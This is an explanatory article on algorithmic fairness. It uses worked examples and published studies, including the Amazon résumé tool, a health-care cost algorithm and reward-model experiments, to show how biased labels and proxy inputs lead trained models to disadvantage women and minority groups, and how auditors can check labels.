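# Detecting and limiting the influence of gender and other sensitive attributes on model outputs

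## Labels, inputs and protected attributes in a trained model

Employers, universities, lenders and hospitals use machine-learning models to help them choose between people. Such a model is a formula that a computer has fitted to past cases, often earlier human decisions such as whom a firm hired or a university admitted. Where those decisions disadvantaged women, older people or an ethnic minority, the formula can disadvantage new applicants from the same groups. Barocas and Selbst (2014) described this problem early on in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*. They wrote that imperfect data can let algorithms "inherit the prejudices of prior decision makers", although advocates of data mining had promised to take human bias out of decisions. Researchers in algorithmic fairness try to measure how strongly a characteristic such as gender affects a model's outputs, and to limit that effect where it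 is unjustified.

### How a model learns

A model is trained on past cases, each with inputs and a label. The inputs are the facts available when someone has to decide, such as years of experience, a degree or the full text of a CV. The label is the recorded answer, for example "hired" or "not hired". Training typically starts with a formula that contains adjustable numbers called weights. The procedure computes a prediction for each past case, compares it with the label, and adjusts the weights to reduce the total error. A linear model, the simplest kind, multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results into a score, so an applicant gets a fixed number of points for each year of experience and another fixed number for a degree. The employer then enters the inputs of new applicants, who have no label yet, and selects those who score above a cut-off.

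*Fairness in machine learning*, a short survey by de Bodt, Mulders and colleagues (April 2026), uses the field's usual notation: X for the inputs, Y for the label, Ŷ for the model's prediction and A for the sensitive attribute, such as gender.

A formula of this kind needs numbers, so developers convert each text, image or record into a list of numbers, called its representation, and the model predicts from that list. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, did this with 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy. Each application contained a résumé, transcripts, three letters of recommendation and short essays. The researchers ran each of the four document types through an OpenAI embedding model, which gives similar texts similar lists of numbers. They kept the first 250 numbers for each type and added some structured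 data, so roughly 1,000 numbers described each applicant. The individual numbers have no readable meaning, so nobody can find an entry for gender by reading the list, or confirm that there isn't one.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also turn text into internal lists of numbers, but developers train them differently, first to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing and then usually on people's ratings of their answers. An employer may ask such a model to rate a CV without ever having supplied a hiring label. The training data still contains past human judgements, but they are spread through the writing and the ratings, where they are much harder to inspect than a column of hiring decisions.

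### A label is a record of something else

The survey by de Bodt and colleagues describes Y as "the true labels". This common phrase is a little misleading, because the labels are only what somebody recorded. An employer wants to know whether an applicant can do the job, and that ability is the target. Isley and colleagues point out that success in a job is hard to define and usually visible only for the people the firm hired. Developers therefore train on the records they have.

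Labels often record someone's judgement. In the master's program, admissions officers gave each application between 4 and 20 points, and a model trained on those points learns to predict the officers' opinions. Other labels record events. Arrests are used as a measure of crime, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) notes that police attention to poorer neighborhoods skews such data against Black Americans. Medical spending has been used as a measure of medical need. Isley and colleagues cite the finding that White patients on average spend more than equally sick Black patients, so a model that predicts spending underrates the needs of Black patients. The spending figures may be accurate, but they differ from medical need, and the difference is larger for one group.

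A label can differ considerably from the target even in a well-run system. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose recruiters contact suitable people about vacancies on behalf of employers. Jobindex does not learn whom the employers hire. It trained its recommender, which matches the text of CVs to the text of job advertisements, on whether the people contacted responded positively or negatively to the suggested job. Over the 27 months of the study, recruiters contacted candidates about 1.35 million times. About 15% of these contacts received a positive response, 14% a negative one and 71% no reply. The label therefore records whether someone was interested in a job, and only for people whom a recruiter had selected and who replied. This may be sensible to predict, but an assessor would be wrong to treat it as a measure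 of ability.

Every label contains some error. If recruiters misjudge men and women equally often and in the same direction, the errors make the model less accurate without favoring either group. Label bias occurs when labels depart from the target systematically and in ways that differ between groups, as when recruiters reject qualified women more often than equally qualified men.

### Protected attributes, and how gender gets into data

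A protected attribute, also called a sensitive attribute, is a characteristic on which decisions should not unfairly depend. The usual lists come from laws. The employment provisions of the U.S. Code (1995) list race, color, religion, sex and national origin, and a separate US statute covers age. In a dataset, the attribute is normally a column with a few permitted values that someone chose. For example, one of the seven datasets that Ceccon and colleagues used, a German credit file, splits people at age 25. The two they analyze by gender, a set of income records called Adult and a collection of chest X-rays, have only male and female. In Adult, 31% of the men and 11% of the women have the label "income above $50,000".

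Gender is less settled than such a column suggests. *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?* (2025) separates linguistic gender, sex and social gender, and describes social gender as fluid and non-binary, but its own measurements use two categories. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020), a study of software that classifies faces, quotes an international standard that ties gender to social and cultural factors and sex to biological ones. The paper acknowledges that "sex" would be the better word for what it studies under that standard, but uses "gender" to match earlier papers. Nearly all the measurements in this field use two recorded categories, so they give little information about people who fit neither.

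The most direct way to collect data on gender is to ask people on a form. *Much Ado About Gender* (2023), a review of research on search engines and similar systems, found that most studies let people state their own gender, though often from only two options. The job site Jobindex used to offer "Male", "Female" and "Not provided". In September 2021 it stopped asking, so that recruiters could not take gender into account, and it also removed names and photographs from recruiters' search results. Because it no longer asked, the company lacked the data needed to check whether men and women fared equally.

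Kaya and Bogers guessed the missing genders from first names. They built a table of names from about 600,000 people who had stated their gender, then gave everyone else the gender most common for their name. The method assigned a gender to 94.5% of the people they tested it on. For those people it scored 99.25 out of 100 on F1, a measure that drops both when the method assigns a gender wrongly and when it misses people who belong in a category. They also repeated the fairness analysis using only self-reported gender and found the same trends. Any assessor who relies on guessed gender ought to run the same check.

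Gender is relatively easy to infer from Danish names. *Agentic Username Suggestion and Multimodal Gender Detection in Online Platforms* (2025) reports that commercial tools exceed 98% accuracy on German names but can fall below 82% on names from East Asian countries. The free tool gender-guesser returns "unknown" for most Chinese, Thai, Korean and Indonesian names, according to *The Legibility Gap* (2026). In an audit, wrong guesses scattered evenly over both groups mix women and men together, which makes a real difference between them look smaller than it is. An "unknown" removes the person from the comparison, and the people removed are mostly of particular ethnic origins.

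Some researchers use photographs to infer gender when first names are not enough. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026), a study of drivers on an online platform, identified the gender of almost 80% of them from first names, chiefly with a French government list, and reached 95% by applying facial recognition to profile photographs. However, according to the 2020 study of face classification software, researchers at the MIT Media Lab found that the accuracy of such software differed substantially between groups.

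A model can also pick up gender from inputs other than a gender column. Application documents contain many explicit signals. To change an applicant's apparent gender, Isley and colleagues had to alter first names, the "he" or "she" in recommendation letters, titles such as "Mrs.", kinship words such as "daughter", job titles such as "waitress", and memberships of fraternities or sororities.

Then there are facts that merely correlate with gender. An input, or a combination of inputs, from which one can infer the protected attribute is a proxy for it. Ceccon and colleagues give a name on a résumé as an example of a single revealing input and a person's browsing history as an example of a revealing combination, and they explain that for this reason deleting the gender field does not suffice. Many proxies are also relevant to the decision. The number of years someone has been programming bears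 on a programming job, and it also differs on average between men and women. (Some authors use the word differently: the "proxy labels" of Isley and colleagues are labels that stand in for the target, and have nothing to do with revealing gender.)

### Using gender, and producing results that differ by gender

People who call a model biased against women may mean that it uses gender, so that changing "she" to "he" in an otherwise identical application changes the score. Or they may mean that its results differ by gender, for example that it selects 40% of the men and 28% of the women.

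Equal treatment of women and men does not imply equal selection rates, or vice versa. Suppose a hospital requires applicants to hold a nursing license, and a larger share of the women have one. The hospital selects women at a higher rate, but would treat a man with the same license identically. Conversely, suppose the women in an applicant pool are better qualified on average, and a model subtracts a few points from every application that mentions a women's college. The model could end up selecting equal shares of women and men, and an assessor who looked only at those shares would miss the penalty.

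A difference in results between women and men is not enough to show what caused it. Kaya and Bogers found that a woman's chance of appearing in the Jobindex recommender's lists of 100 candidates was on average 64% of a man's. They suggest that the algorithm may have learned historical biases from the years when recruiters still saw names and photographs. But the comparison covers all the CVs online at the time, regardless of occupation, so a run of vacancies in fields where few women work would also lower the ratio, even if the recommender did not use gender. Distinguishing between these explanations requires changing the signals of gender and observing the output, or comparing women and men with similar qualifications.

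US law calls the two sides of this distinction disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means deciding by the protected attribute or by a stand-in for it. According to *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), this is fairly easy to recognize in a trained model, because one can establish by reading the code or by experiment whether the model has and uses an input that indicates the protected group. Disparate impact means that a rule which is neutral on its face burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, asks of any hiring screen, "does it actually measure what the job requires?" The nursing license easily passes that test. For many other criteria the answer is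 open to dispute, and Isley and colleagues found disparate impact hard to assess in admissions because people disagree about which qualities a university should reward.

European Union law similarly distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. EUR-Lex's *Gender equality in the labour market*, an official summary, defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favorably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of sex, and indirect discrimination as an apparently neutral practice that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage.

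Trained models produce many cases that don't fit neatly into either concept. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) describe proxy discrimination, in which a neutral-looking practice is useful to a firm at least partly because it tracks membership of a protected group. Firms once had to do this intentionally, for instance by choosing customers by zip code to avoid a minority. With a trained model, a firm can do it unknowingly, because it may know only that an input improves the predictions. Prince and Schwarcz class this under disparate impact, a doctrine whose standing in the United States is now contested. In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the federal employment guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. Its opinion does not amend the underlying statute or end private and state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*,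 2026).

### A running example

A hypothetical employer has had 1,000 applicants, 500 women and 500 men. In each group, 200 people were qualified, meaning they could do the job well. Recruiters marked every unqualified applicant "unsuitable" and every qualified man "suitable", but they also marked 60 of the 200 qualified women "unsuitable".

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
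| Truly qualified (the target) | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Qualified but marked "unsuitable" | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Marked "suitable" (recorded positives) | 140 | 200 | 340 |
| Marked "unsuitable" (recorded negatives) | 360 | 300 | 660 |

The recruiters' labels match the target for 940 of the 1,000 applicants. The other 60 are all qualified women whom the recruiters labelled unsuitable. As a result, 28% of women and 40% of men are labelled suitable, when the true figure is 40% for both.

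The table can include its second and third rows only because the example is invented. A real employer's files would contain 140 positive labels for women and 200 for men, with the 60 misjudged women unmarked among the 360 negatives. The files would be the same if the recruiters had made no mistakes and only 140 of the women had been qualified. Later sections reuse these numbers.

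## How biased labels and correlated inputs produce unfair outputs

Suppose the employer in the running example trains a model on its recruiters' labels. The CVs show clearly who is qualified, and there is no gender column. Of the 400 qualified applicants, the recruiters marked all 200 men and 140 of the 200 women "suitable". If nothing in the CVs revealed gender, the model could not distinguish the qualified women from the qualified men, and its most accurate prediction for each of them would be an 85% chance of the label "suitable" (340 out of 400). The recruiters' mistakes would lower the predictions for qualified men and women equally.

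But CVs do reveal gender. If they reveal it perfectly, the most accurate predictions are 100% for qualified men and 70% for qualified women, because the recruiters marked those shares "suitable". This can happen without anyone writing a rule about women. If applicants who mention a women's sports team have negative labels more often than their other inputs would suggest, training reduces total error by lowering the weight of that mention.

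Most real CVs fall in between. If the inputs imply a probability p that a qualified applicant is a man, the most accurate prediction is 70% plus 30% times p. A qualified man whose CV resembles the women's CVs, with p = 0.2, gets 76%. The penalty therefore falls on anyone whose CV resembles the women's, including some men, and is smaller for women whose CVs resemble the men's.

How much harm this does depends on how the employer uses the predictions. With a cut-off of 50%, the employer would still select every qualified woman. But if the CVs reveal gender perfectly and the employer gives its only 200 interview slots to the highest-ranked applicants, all 200 go to men.

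### Why leaving out the attribute fails

The model in this example never had a gender column, so deleting that column, the remedy most people think of first, could not have helped. *Fairway* (2020), a paper on building fair software, reports that deleting the protected columns from the training and test data of five datasets caused almost no change in its measures of bias.

Deleting the sensitive column can also distort the weights of legitimate inputs. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, demonstrates this with ten invented employees. Each earns 1,000 a month plus 100 for every year of education, and immigrants earn 500 less. Fitting salary to education alone gives 602 + 128 × years of education. The immigrants average 4 years of education and the natives 6.6, so the formula attributes part of the immigrants' lower pay to their having less education, and overstates how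 much each year adds to salary. A fit that includes ethnicity recovers the correct 100 per year.

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The error in the weight equals

> β × Cov(x, s) / Var(x)

where β is the effect of the omitted attribute (here −500), Cov(x, s) measures how education and the attribute vary together, and Var(x) measures how widely education varies. In the example this comes to −500 × −0.65 / 11.61, or 28. The error disappears only if the attribute has no effect on salaries or is uncorrelated with education. Collecting more data does not help.

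In this example, removing ethnicity from the formula reduces discrimination but doesn't eliminate it, which is weaker support than Žliobaitė needs to conclude that removing the attribute is likely to amplify discrimination. In the original salaries, natives earn 760 more than immigrants on average, 260 because of education and 500 because of the penalty. Without ethnicity in the formula, the gap falls to 333, and 73 of the penalty remains as an inflated reward for education. So little remains because education is only loosely related to ethnicity in the example. Rich inputs, such as a full set of application documents, reveal far more about ethnicity.

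### How much label bias reaches the output

Isley and colleagues worked out how the amount of bias in a model's outputs depends on what the inputs reveal. They measure bias with a paired test, which compares the model's outputs for two versions of an application that differ only in signals of gender. The bias is the average score of the male versions minus that of the female versions.

Their derivation treats each recorded label as the true score plus a shift. The shift may vary randomly from person to person, but among applicants of the same gender it must be unrelated to what the application contains. A model that predicts the recorded labels as accurately as its representation allows outputs, for each applicant, the average label of people with the same representation. That average is the sum of their average true score, which a model trained on true labels would output, and their average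 shift.

The people who share a representation may include both men and women. If p is the share of men among them, their average shift is p times the men's average shift plus (1 − p) times the women's, which can be rearranged as

> women's average shift + p × (men's average shift − women's average shift)

Subtract the output for the female version of an application from the output for the male version, and the women's average shift cancels because it appears in both. Averaging over all applicants gives the result:

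> bias with biased labels = bias with true labels + label advantage × gender-revealing term

The label advantage is the men's average shift minus the women's. The gender-revealing term is the average rise in p when someone rewrites an application from female to male. It is 0 if rewriting leaves p unchanged and 1 if it moves p from 0 to 1.

In the admissions data that Isley and colleagues used, the gender-revealing term was 0.91. On a scale from 4 to 20, if men's labels are 1 point too high on average and women's 1 point too low, the label advantage is 2 points. The biased labels then add 2 × 0.91 = 1.82 points to the paired-test bias, which is over nine-tenths of the gap in the labels.

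The running example doesn't satisfy the formula's assumption because the recruiters misjudged only qualified women, so the shift depends on what is in the CV. The formula does hold among qualified applicants, where the label advantage is 30 percentage points and the prediction rises by 30 points times the change in p.

### The admissions experiment

To see how this affects selection, Isley and colleagues took the 1,112 applications to the master's program and treated the admissions officers' scores as the truth. They then created biased labels by adding a random amount, averaging b points, to each man's score and subtracting a random amount with the same average from each woman's. For each value of b, raised in steps from 0 to 2.5, they fitted a ridge regression, a linear model that penalizes large weights, to predict these labels from the numbers representing each application. They left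 out gender, scored every applicant with a model fitted to other applicants, and "admitted" the top 20%.

The numbers revealed gender almost perfectly. A model that predicted gender from them reached an AUC of 99.6%, which means that it rated a random man as more likely to be male than a random woman 99.6% of the time. (An AUC of 50% is chance.)

The bias in the paired test grew with b, closely following the formula. The share of women among those admitted fell steeply and was effectively zero at b = 2.5, where the label bias adds 5 × 0.91 = 4.55 points to the difference between the versions. Since most applicants score between 10 and 17, hardly any women could remain in the top fifth. The admitted class also got worse by the officers' original scores, because less qualified men replaced more qualified women.

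Isley and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second embedding model. Its embeddings predicted gender nearly as well, with an AUC of 98.2%, but its gender-revealing term was only 0.67, so a b of 1 adds 1.34 points, compared with 1.82 for the first model. AUC measures only whether men rank above women, while the formula depends on how far the estimated probability moves when someone changes the names and pronouns. A high AUC therefore indicates that the model can pass on label bias, but not how large that bias will be.

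The pattern also held for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, though they followed the formula less closely. It also held when the researchers biased the labels by race among domestic applicants.

### Flipped labels, missing groups and proxies

Ceccon and colleagues ran a broader study on seven datasets that differ widely in how well the inputs reveal the protected attribute. In the training data, they flipped a share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative, the same mistake the recruiters made with 30% of the qualified women in the running example. They withheld the protected attribute from the models and tested them on data with unaltered labels. In other runs, they left the labels unchanged and removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data.

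They report the equal opportunity gap, which is the difference between two groups' true positive rates. In hiring, the true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the model selects. In Adult, it is the share of people earning over $50,000 whom the model correctly identifies. For Adult by gender, with a logistic regression (a linear model for yes-or-no labels), the gaps were:

| Share of women's positive labels flipped, or of women removed | None | 20% | 80% | 100% |
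|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap after flipping labels | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Gap after removing women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

Flipping a fifth of the women's positive labels widened the gap as much as removing every woman from the training data. The flips changed only about 2% of the women's records, because few women in the Adult dataset have a positive label. As the share of these labels flipped rose from none to all, the true positive rate for women fell from 0.53 to 0.05, while the rate for men stayed at about 0.60.

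Whether removing the disadvantaged group widens the gap more than flipping labels does depends somewhat on the type of model. With a random forest, removing all the women widened the gap to 0.30, compared with 0.20 from flipping 20% of the labels. But in most of the other datasets, removing the disadvantaged group changed little. A model trained only on men can work for women if the same inputs predict the outcome for both.

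Ceccon and colleagues suggest that when labels are mildly biased, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of training. With 20% of the labels flipped, leaving the group out produced a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons, but only one of those differences clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs. They warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion, and recommend keeping scarce data on disadvantaged groups for testing.

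The damage from flipped labels was greatest where the other inputs revealed the attribute best:

| Dataset and attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Gap, no flips | Gap, all positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, gender | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Crime in US communities, ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Adult, gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
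| Skin photographs, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Compas (reoffending), ethnicity | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Folktables (employment), ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The ranking alone is weak evidence that proxies matter, because these datasets differ in many other ways. But Ceccon and colleagues also removed, one by one, the inputs in Adult and Folktables most correlated with the sensitive attribute. As the attribute became harder to predict, flipped labels had less effect on the gap.

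An assessor who looked only at the small gap for Compas would miss how much the false labels harmed both groups. Compas holds records of US defendants, and the positive label is "did not reoffend". Flipping all of the Black defendants' positive labels to negative lowered the true positive rate from 0.68 to 0.07 for Black defendants and from 0.85 to 0.22 for white defendants. The inputs barely distinguished the two groups, so the false labels lowered the predictions for both, just as all qualified applicants drop to 85% in the running example when CVs do not reveal gender.

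*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (Stanley, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tested this more cleanly by using groups that were either perfectly recognizable or not recognizable at all. The models classified breast tissue in mammograms as dense or not dense. The recognizable groups were images from three makes of scanner, and the unrecognizable ones were random thirds of the data. In one group at a time, the researchers relabeled 30% of the patients in the less extreme of the two dense categories as "not dense". When they did this to images from Fujifilm scanners, which made up 2.7% of the data, the true positive rate for that make fell from 0.92 to 0.75, while the rates for the other two hardly changed. When they did it to a random third, the true positive rates for all three thirds stayed close together.

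This agrees with a derivation in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023), which shows that if a group is easy to recognize, mislabeling its positive cases as negative lowers the true positive rate for that group and leaves other groups mostly unaffected. How easily groups can be recognized varies, so it has to be measured in each case. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports AUCs for recognizing groups from 0.642 to 0.986 across eleven combinations of medical image dataset and attribute.

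The mammogram study also showed that biased labels can distort the choice of cut-off. Stanley and colleagues set theirs on a separate validation set so that 10% of the negative cases would be classified as positive. When they had mislabelled images from the Hologic scanners, which produced 89% of the data, the true positive rate for Hologic was 0.90 if the validation labels were correct and 0.52 if they had the same bias. The mislabelled dense images counted as false alarms, so the cut-off had to rise to keep false alarms at 10%. An employer that chooses its cut-off using its own recruiters' labels runs the same risk.

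Large language models can pick up label bias from people's ratings of their answers. Developers often train a reward model on judgements about which answer is better, then use its scores to select answers for training the language model. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) asked language models to recommend either a mostly female occupation or a mostly male one to people, and varied the people's names and pronouns. The researchers then corrupted the preference labels by reversing, with a set probability, each judgement that favored the less stereotypical answer.

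Standard reward models reproduced this bias. As the researchers reversed more judgements, the language models trained with these reward models recommended stereotypical jobs more often. They also made more stereotyped film recommendations, although the training covered only jobs. Gaebler and colleagues found similar results with three openly available models, GPT-OSS, Gemma and Qwen. An audit limited to the task that received the biased ratings could therefore miss some of the effect.

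### Limits of artificial label bias

Researchers inject bias themselves so that they know how much they added, but they still need some labels to treat as correct. Ceccon and colleagues call their test data unbiased only in the sense that they did not alter it. If the original labels already disadvantage a group, the results show the effect of adding to that bias. The admissions officers' scores may be biased too, so Isley and colleagues also tried first-year grades in quantitative courses, which leave less room for biased judgement. Injected bias again shifted the gender mix of the students selected by models that used text embeddings.

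The share of labels flipped can also be unrealistically high. If a firm's recruiters rejected every qualified woman, the bias would probably be obvious without a statistical audit, so the results for 20% of labels flipped are more useful than those for 80% or 100%.

Real mistakes are also unlikely to be random. Recruiters probably misjudge borderline applicants more often than outstanding ones, and Stanley and colleagues altered only the more ambiguous dense images for a similar reason. Recruiters may also undervalue things that women tend to have done. Isley and colleagues simulated this kind of bias by raising the scores of applicants with degrees in business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men, and lowering everyone else's. They then trained a model on explicit admissions criteria that revealed little about gender. The model showed almost no bias in the paired test, but the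 quality of the admitted class still declined as the advantage given to those degrees grew. The paired test changed applicants' names and pronouns but not their degrees, so it did not detect that the model had learned to overvalue certain degrees.

Some evidence comes from naturally occurring label bias. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) compares automatically produced labels for medical images with more reliable ones and finds that the automatic labels were biased between age groups. A model trained on them amplified the bias, even though the training data was balanced by age. This supports the general mechanism but does not show how large the effect is in hiring.

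### Biased outputs from accurate labels

The formula of Isley and colleagues includes a term for the bias of a model trained on true labels, which can be nonzero. In their admissions data, this term was −0.64 ± 0.56 points, meaning that the model scored the male version of an application lower than the female version even with no bias added to the labels.

In the running example, the employer's files would be the same if the recruiters had made no mistakes and only 140 of the women were qualified. Let us also assume that the qualified applicants are exactly those with a professional license, which the CVs don't mention. If the CVs reveal gender but nothing else relevant, the most accurate prediction is 28% for every woman and 40% for every man. Changing "she" to "he" then raises the prediction by 12 percentage points, even though every label is correct. The difference disappears if the employer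 adds the license to the inputs.

This is omitted-variable bias again, but now the missing input is relevant to the job and gender stands in for it. Isley and colleagues show how to compute the effect on a linear model's output. They find how much each number in the representation changes on average when the gender signals change, multiply that change by the number's weight, and add up the products. A number contributes if it changes with the gender signals and helps to predict the label. They suggest that their embeddings failed to capture some qualities that the officers valued and that were more common among women. They give public service as an example.

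Two findings support this reading. Adding better information, including applicants' past academic performance, almost eliminated the bias. And among applicants who were alike on the program's own criteria, the officers scored men 0.17 points higher than women, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.41, so there is no sign that the officers favored women. The baseline bias is only just distinguishable from zero, so I would not rely on it heavily.

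An auditor who suspects that a model relies on a proxy because an input is missing can add the input, retrain the model and check whether it relies less on the proxy. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes this test but notes that if the proxy and the new input predict the label equally well, a ridge regression may split the weight equally between them. The model may therefore still rely partly on the proxy even when the missing input was the original cause.

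### Amazon's résumé tool

The best-known case of a biased hiring model fits both explanations. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, cites five people familiar with the project. Starting in 2014, an Amazon team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, using some 50,000 terms from past résumés. The tool rated applicants from one to five stars, and by 2015 the company had realized that its ratings for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models penalized résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges.

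Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to these terms, but they could still have sorted applicants in other discriminatory ways. The company disbanded the team by the start of 2017. It told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

People usually attribute the penalty to biased past hiring decisions. Dastin points to the previous ten years of résumés, most of which came from men. A male majority alone is not enough to explain the penalty. If Amazon had hired women and men at the same rate, and the models had learned to predict who was hired, the word "women's" would not have predicted rejection. Dastin does not specify what the models were trained to predict, so the biased-label explanation remains an inference.

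Isley and colleagues suggest omitted inputs as another explanation. If the models lacked good information about ability, and the missing information was correlated with gender, "women's" could have acquired a negative weight even with accurate labels. Some details in Dastin's report fit this explanation. The models gave little weight to programming skills that were common among applicants, favored verbs such as "executed" and "captured" that appear more often on male engineers' résumés, and often recommended unqualified people. But models trained on biased decisions could have behaved the same way, and a skill that nearly every applicant lists does little to help predict any label.

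To tell whether biased labels or missing inputs caused the unfair outputs, one would need to compare the labels with a better measure of ability, or add the missing information and retrain the model. The answer would have mattered to Amazon, which needed better labels if the decisions were biased and better information about applicants if inputs were missing, but got neither by neutralizing individual words.

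## Checking the labels

An assessor who suspects biased labels should start by writing down what the model is meant to predict, without mentioning the label. For a hiring model, this might be "can do this job well within six months of starting". Comparing that description with a label such as "hired" or "invited to interview" makes it easier to see how the label differs from ability and to think of people it would misrepresent.

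The next thing to check is who or what produced the labels, and what information they had. Recruiters who saw candidates' names could have reacted to gender. Software also makes mistakes, and in the chest X-ray collection that Ceccon and colleagues used, a program extracted the disease labels from radiologists' reports. Some labels exist only for part of the population, as at Jobindex, where most candidates never replied.

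The assessor then needs a second measure of the target that is less affected by the same bias. An employer could set a work test and have it scored without names. Supervisors' later ratings are less suitable because supervisors may share the recruiters' prejudices, and they rate only people the firm hired.

With two measures, the assessor can hold one constant and compare the groups on the other. Suppose everyone in the running example takes a work test that measures ability perfectly. Among applicants marked "unsuitable", 60 of the 360 women (17%) pass and none of the 300 men do. Among applicants who pass, the recruiters marked 70% of the women and 100% of the men "suitable".

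Both comparisons are worth making, because the first can mislead when the groups differ in ability. Suppose recruiters misjudge one in ten applicants, whatever their gender or ability, in a pool where 40% of the men and 20% of the women are qualified. About 7% of the rejected men and 3% of the rejected women would be qualified. This would look like bias against men, although the recruiters treated both groups alike. The second comparison would show that they accepted 90% of the qualified people in each group.

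### A health-care algorithm trained on costs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known check of this kind. It examined how a large academic hospital used a commercial algorithm that helped US health systems choose patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital treated this prediction as a measure of medical need. It automatically identified patients for the program if their prediction was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

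The researchers had scores, costs and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm looked fair when judged by cost, the label it predicted. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and White patients had costs of $4,995.

As a second measure, Obermeyer and colleagues counted each patient's active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and White patients had 3.8. Diagnoses also depend on access to doctors, so this count may understate how ill the Black patients were. Black patients also had worse clinical measurements, such as blood pressure and blood sugar, than White patients with the same score.

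"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" compared the cost labels of Black and White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, so the label understated their needs.

The most quoted result comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. (The abstract can be misread as meaning that 46.5% of Black patients would get help.) The simulation used patients' actual health in the year the algorithm was predicting, which cannot be known in advance, so a better label alone would not achieve this increase.

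The researchers got a more realistic estimate by training three models in the same way on different labels. The table describes the patients above the 97th percentile of each model's score.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
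| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the Black share of the group, and the group still accounted for a large part of all costs. Doctors' judgement had made much less difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the program, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled people at random among those with similar scores.

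The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers then suggested a label that combined health with costs, while keeping the same inputs and training process. The new label reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

These figures describe one product about a decade ago and are not evidence about current systems. In later work, Ceccon and colleagues recommend that developers routinely look for several candidate labels and compare them. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the same case to study how the choice of inputs matters when the label is biased. For example, distance from a hospital might help predict spending but make the score a worse guide to need.

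Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, added known biases to datasets with little discrimination and confirmed that testing a model on biased labels can give misleading results. In the running example, a model that copied the recruiters exactly would have a true positive rate of 100% for both women and men when measured against the recruiters' labels. Measured against the target, the rate would be 70% for women and 100% for men.

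### Why the data alone cannot reveal label bias

Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the problem because the hospital had health records as well as costs. The employer in the running example has only its files, which contain 140 positive labels for women and 200 for men. If the CVs are informative, the employer may also notice that the recruiters rejected 60 women whose CVs look as good as those of the men they accepted.

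Biased recruiters would explain this, but so would a real difference that the CVs leave out, such as a required license that those 60 women lacked, as the recruiters learned by phone. If the recruiters never accept an unqualified woman, then

> women marked "suitable" = qualified women × (1 − share of qualified women whom the recruiters missed)

The files give the left side, 140, but neither of the quantities on the right. Many combinations fit:

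| Share of qualified women missed | Qualified women |
|---|---|
| 0% | 140 |
| 10% | 156 |
| 20% | 175 |
| 30% | 200 |

To choose between these rows, the employer needs an assumption or a measurement from outside the files. More applicants of the same kind would not help. Assuming that women and men with equally good CVs are equally likely to be qualified leads to the last row. That assumption may be reasonable for some jobs and wrong for others, and giving a work test to some of the rejected women would help check it.

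Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data that contains real group differences. Kusner and Loftus (2020) make the more general point in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that many causal explanations can fit the same dataset, so choosing between them takes experiments and expert knowledge.

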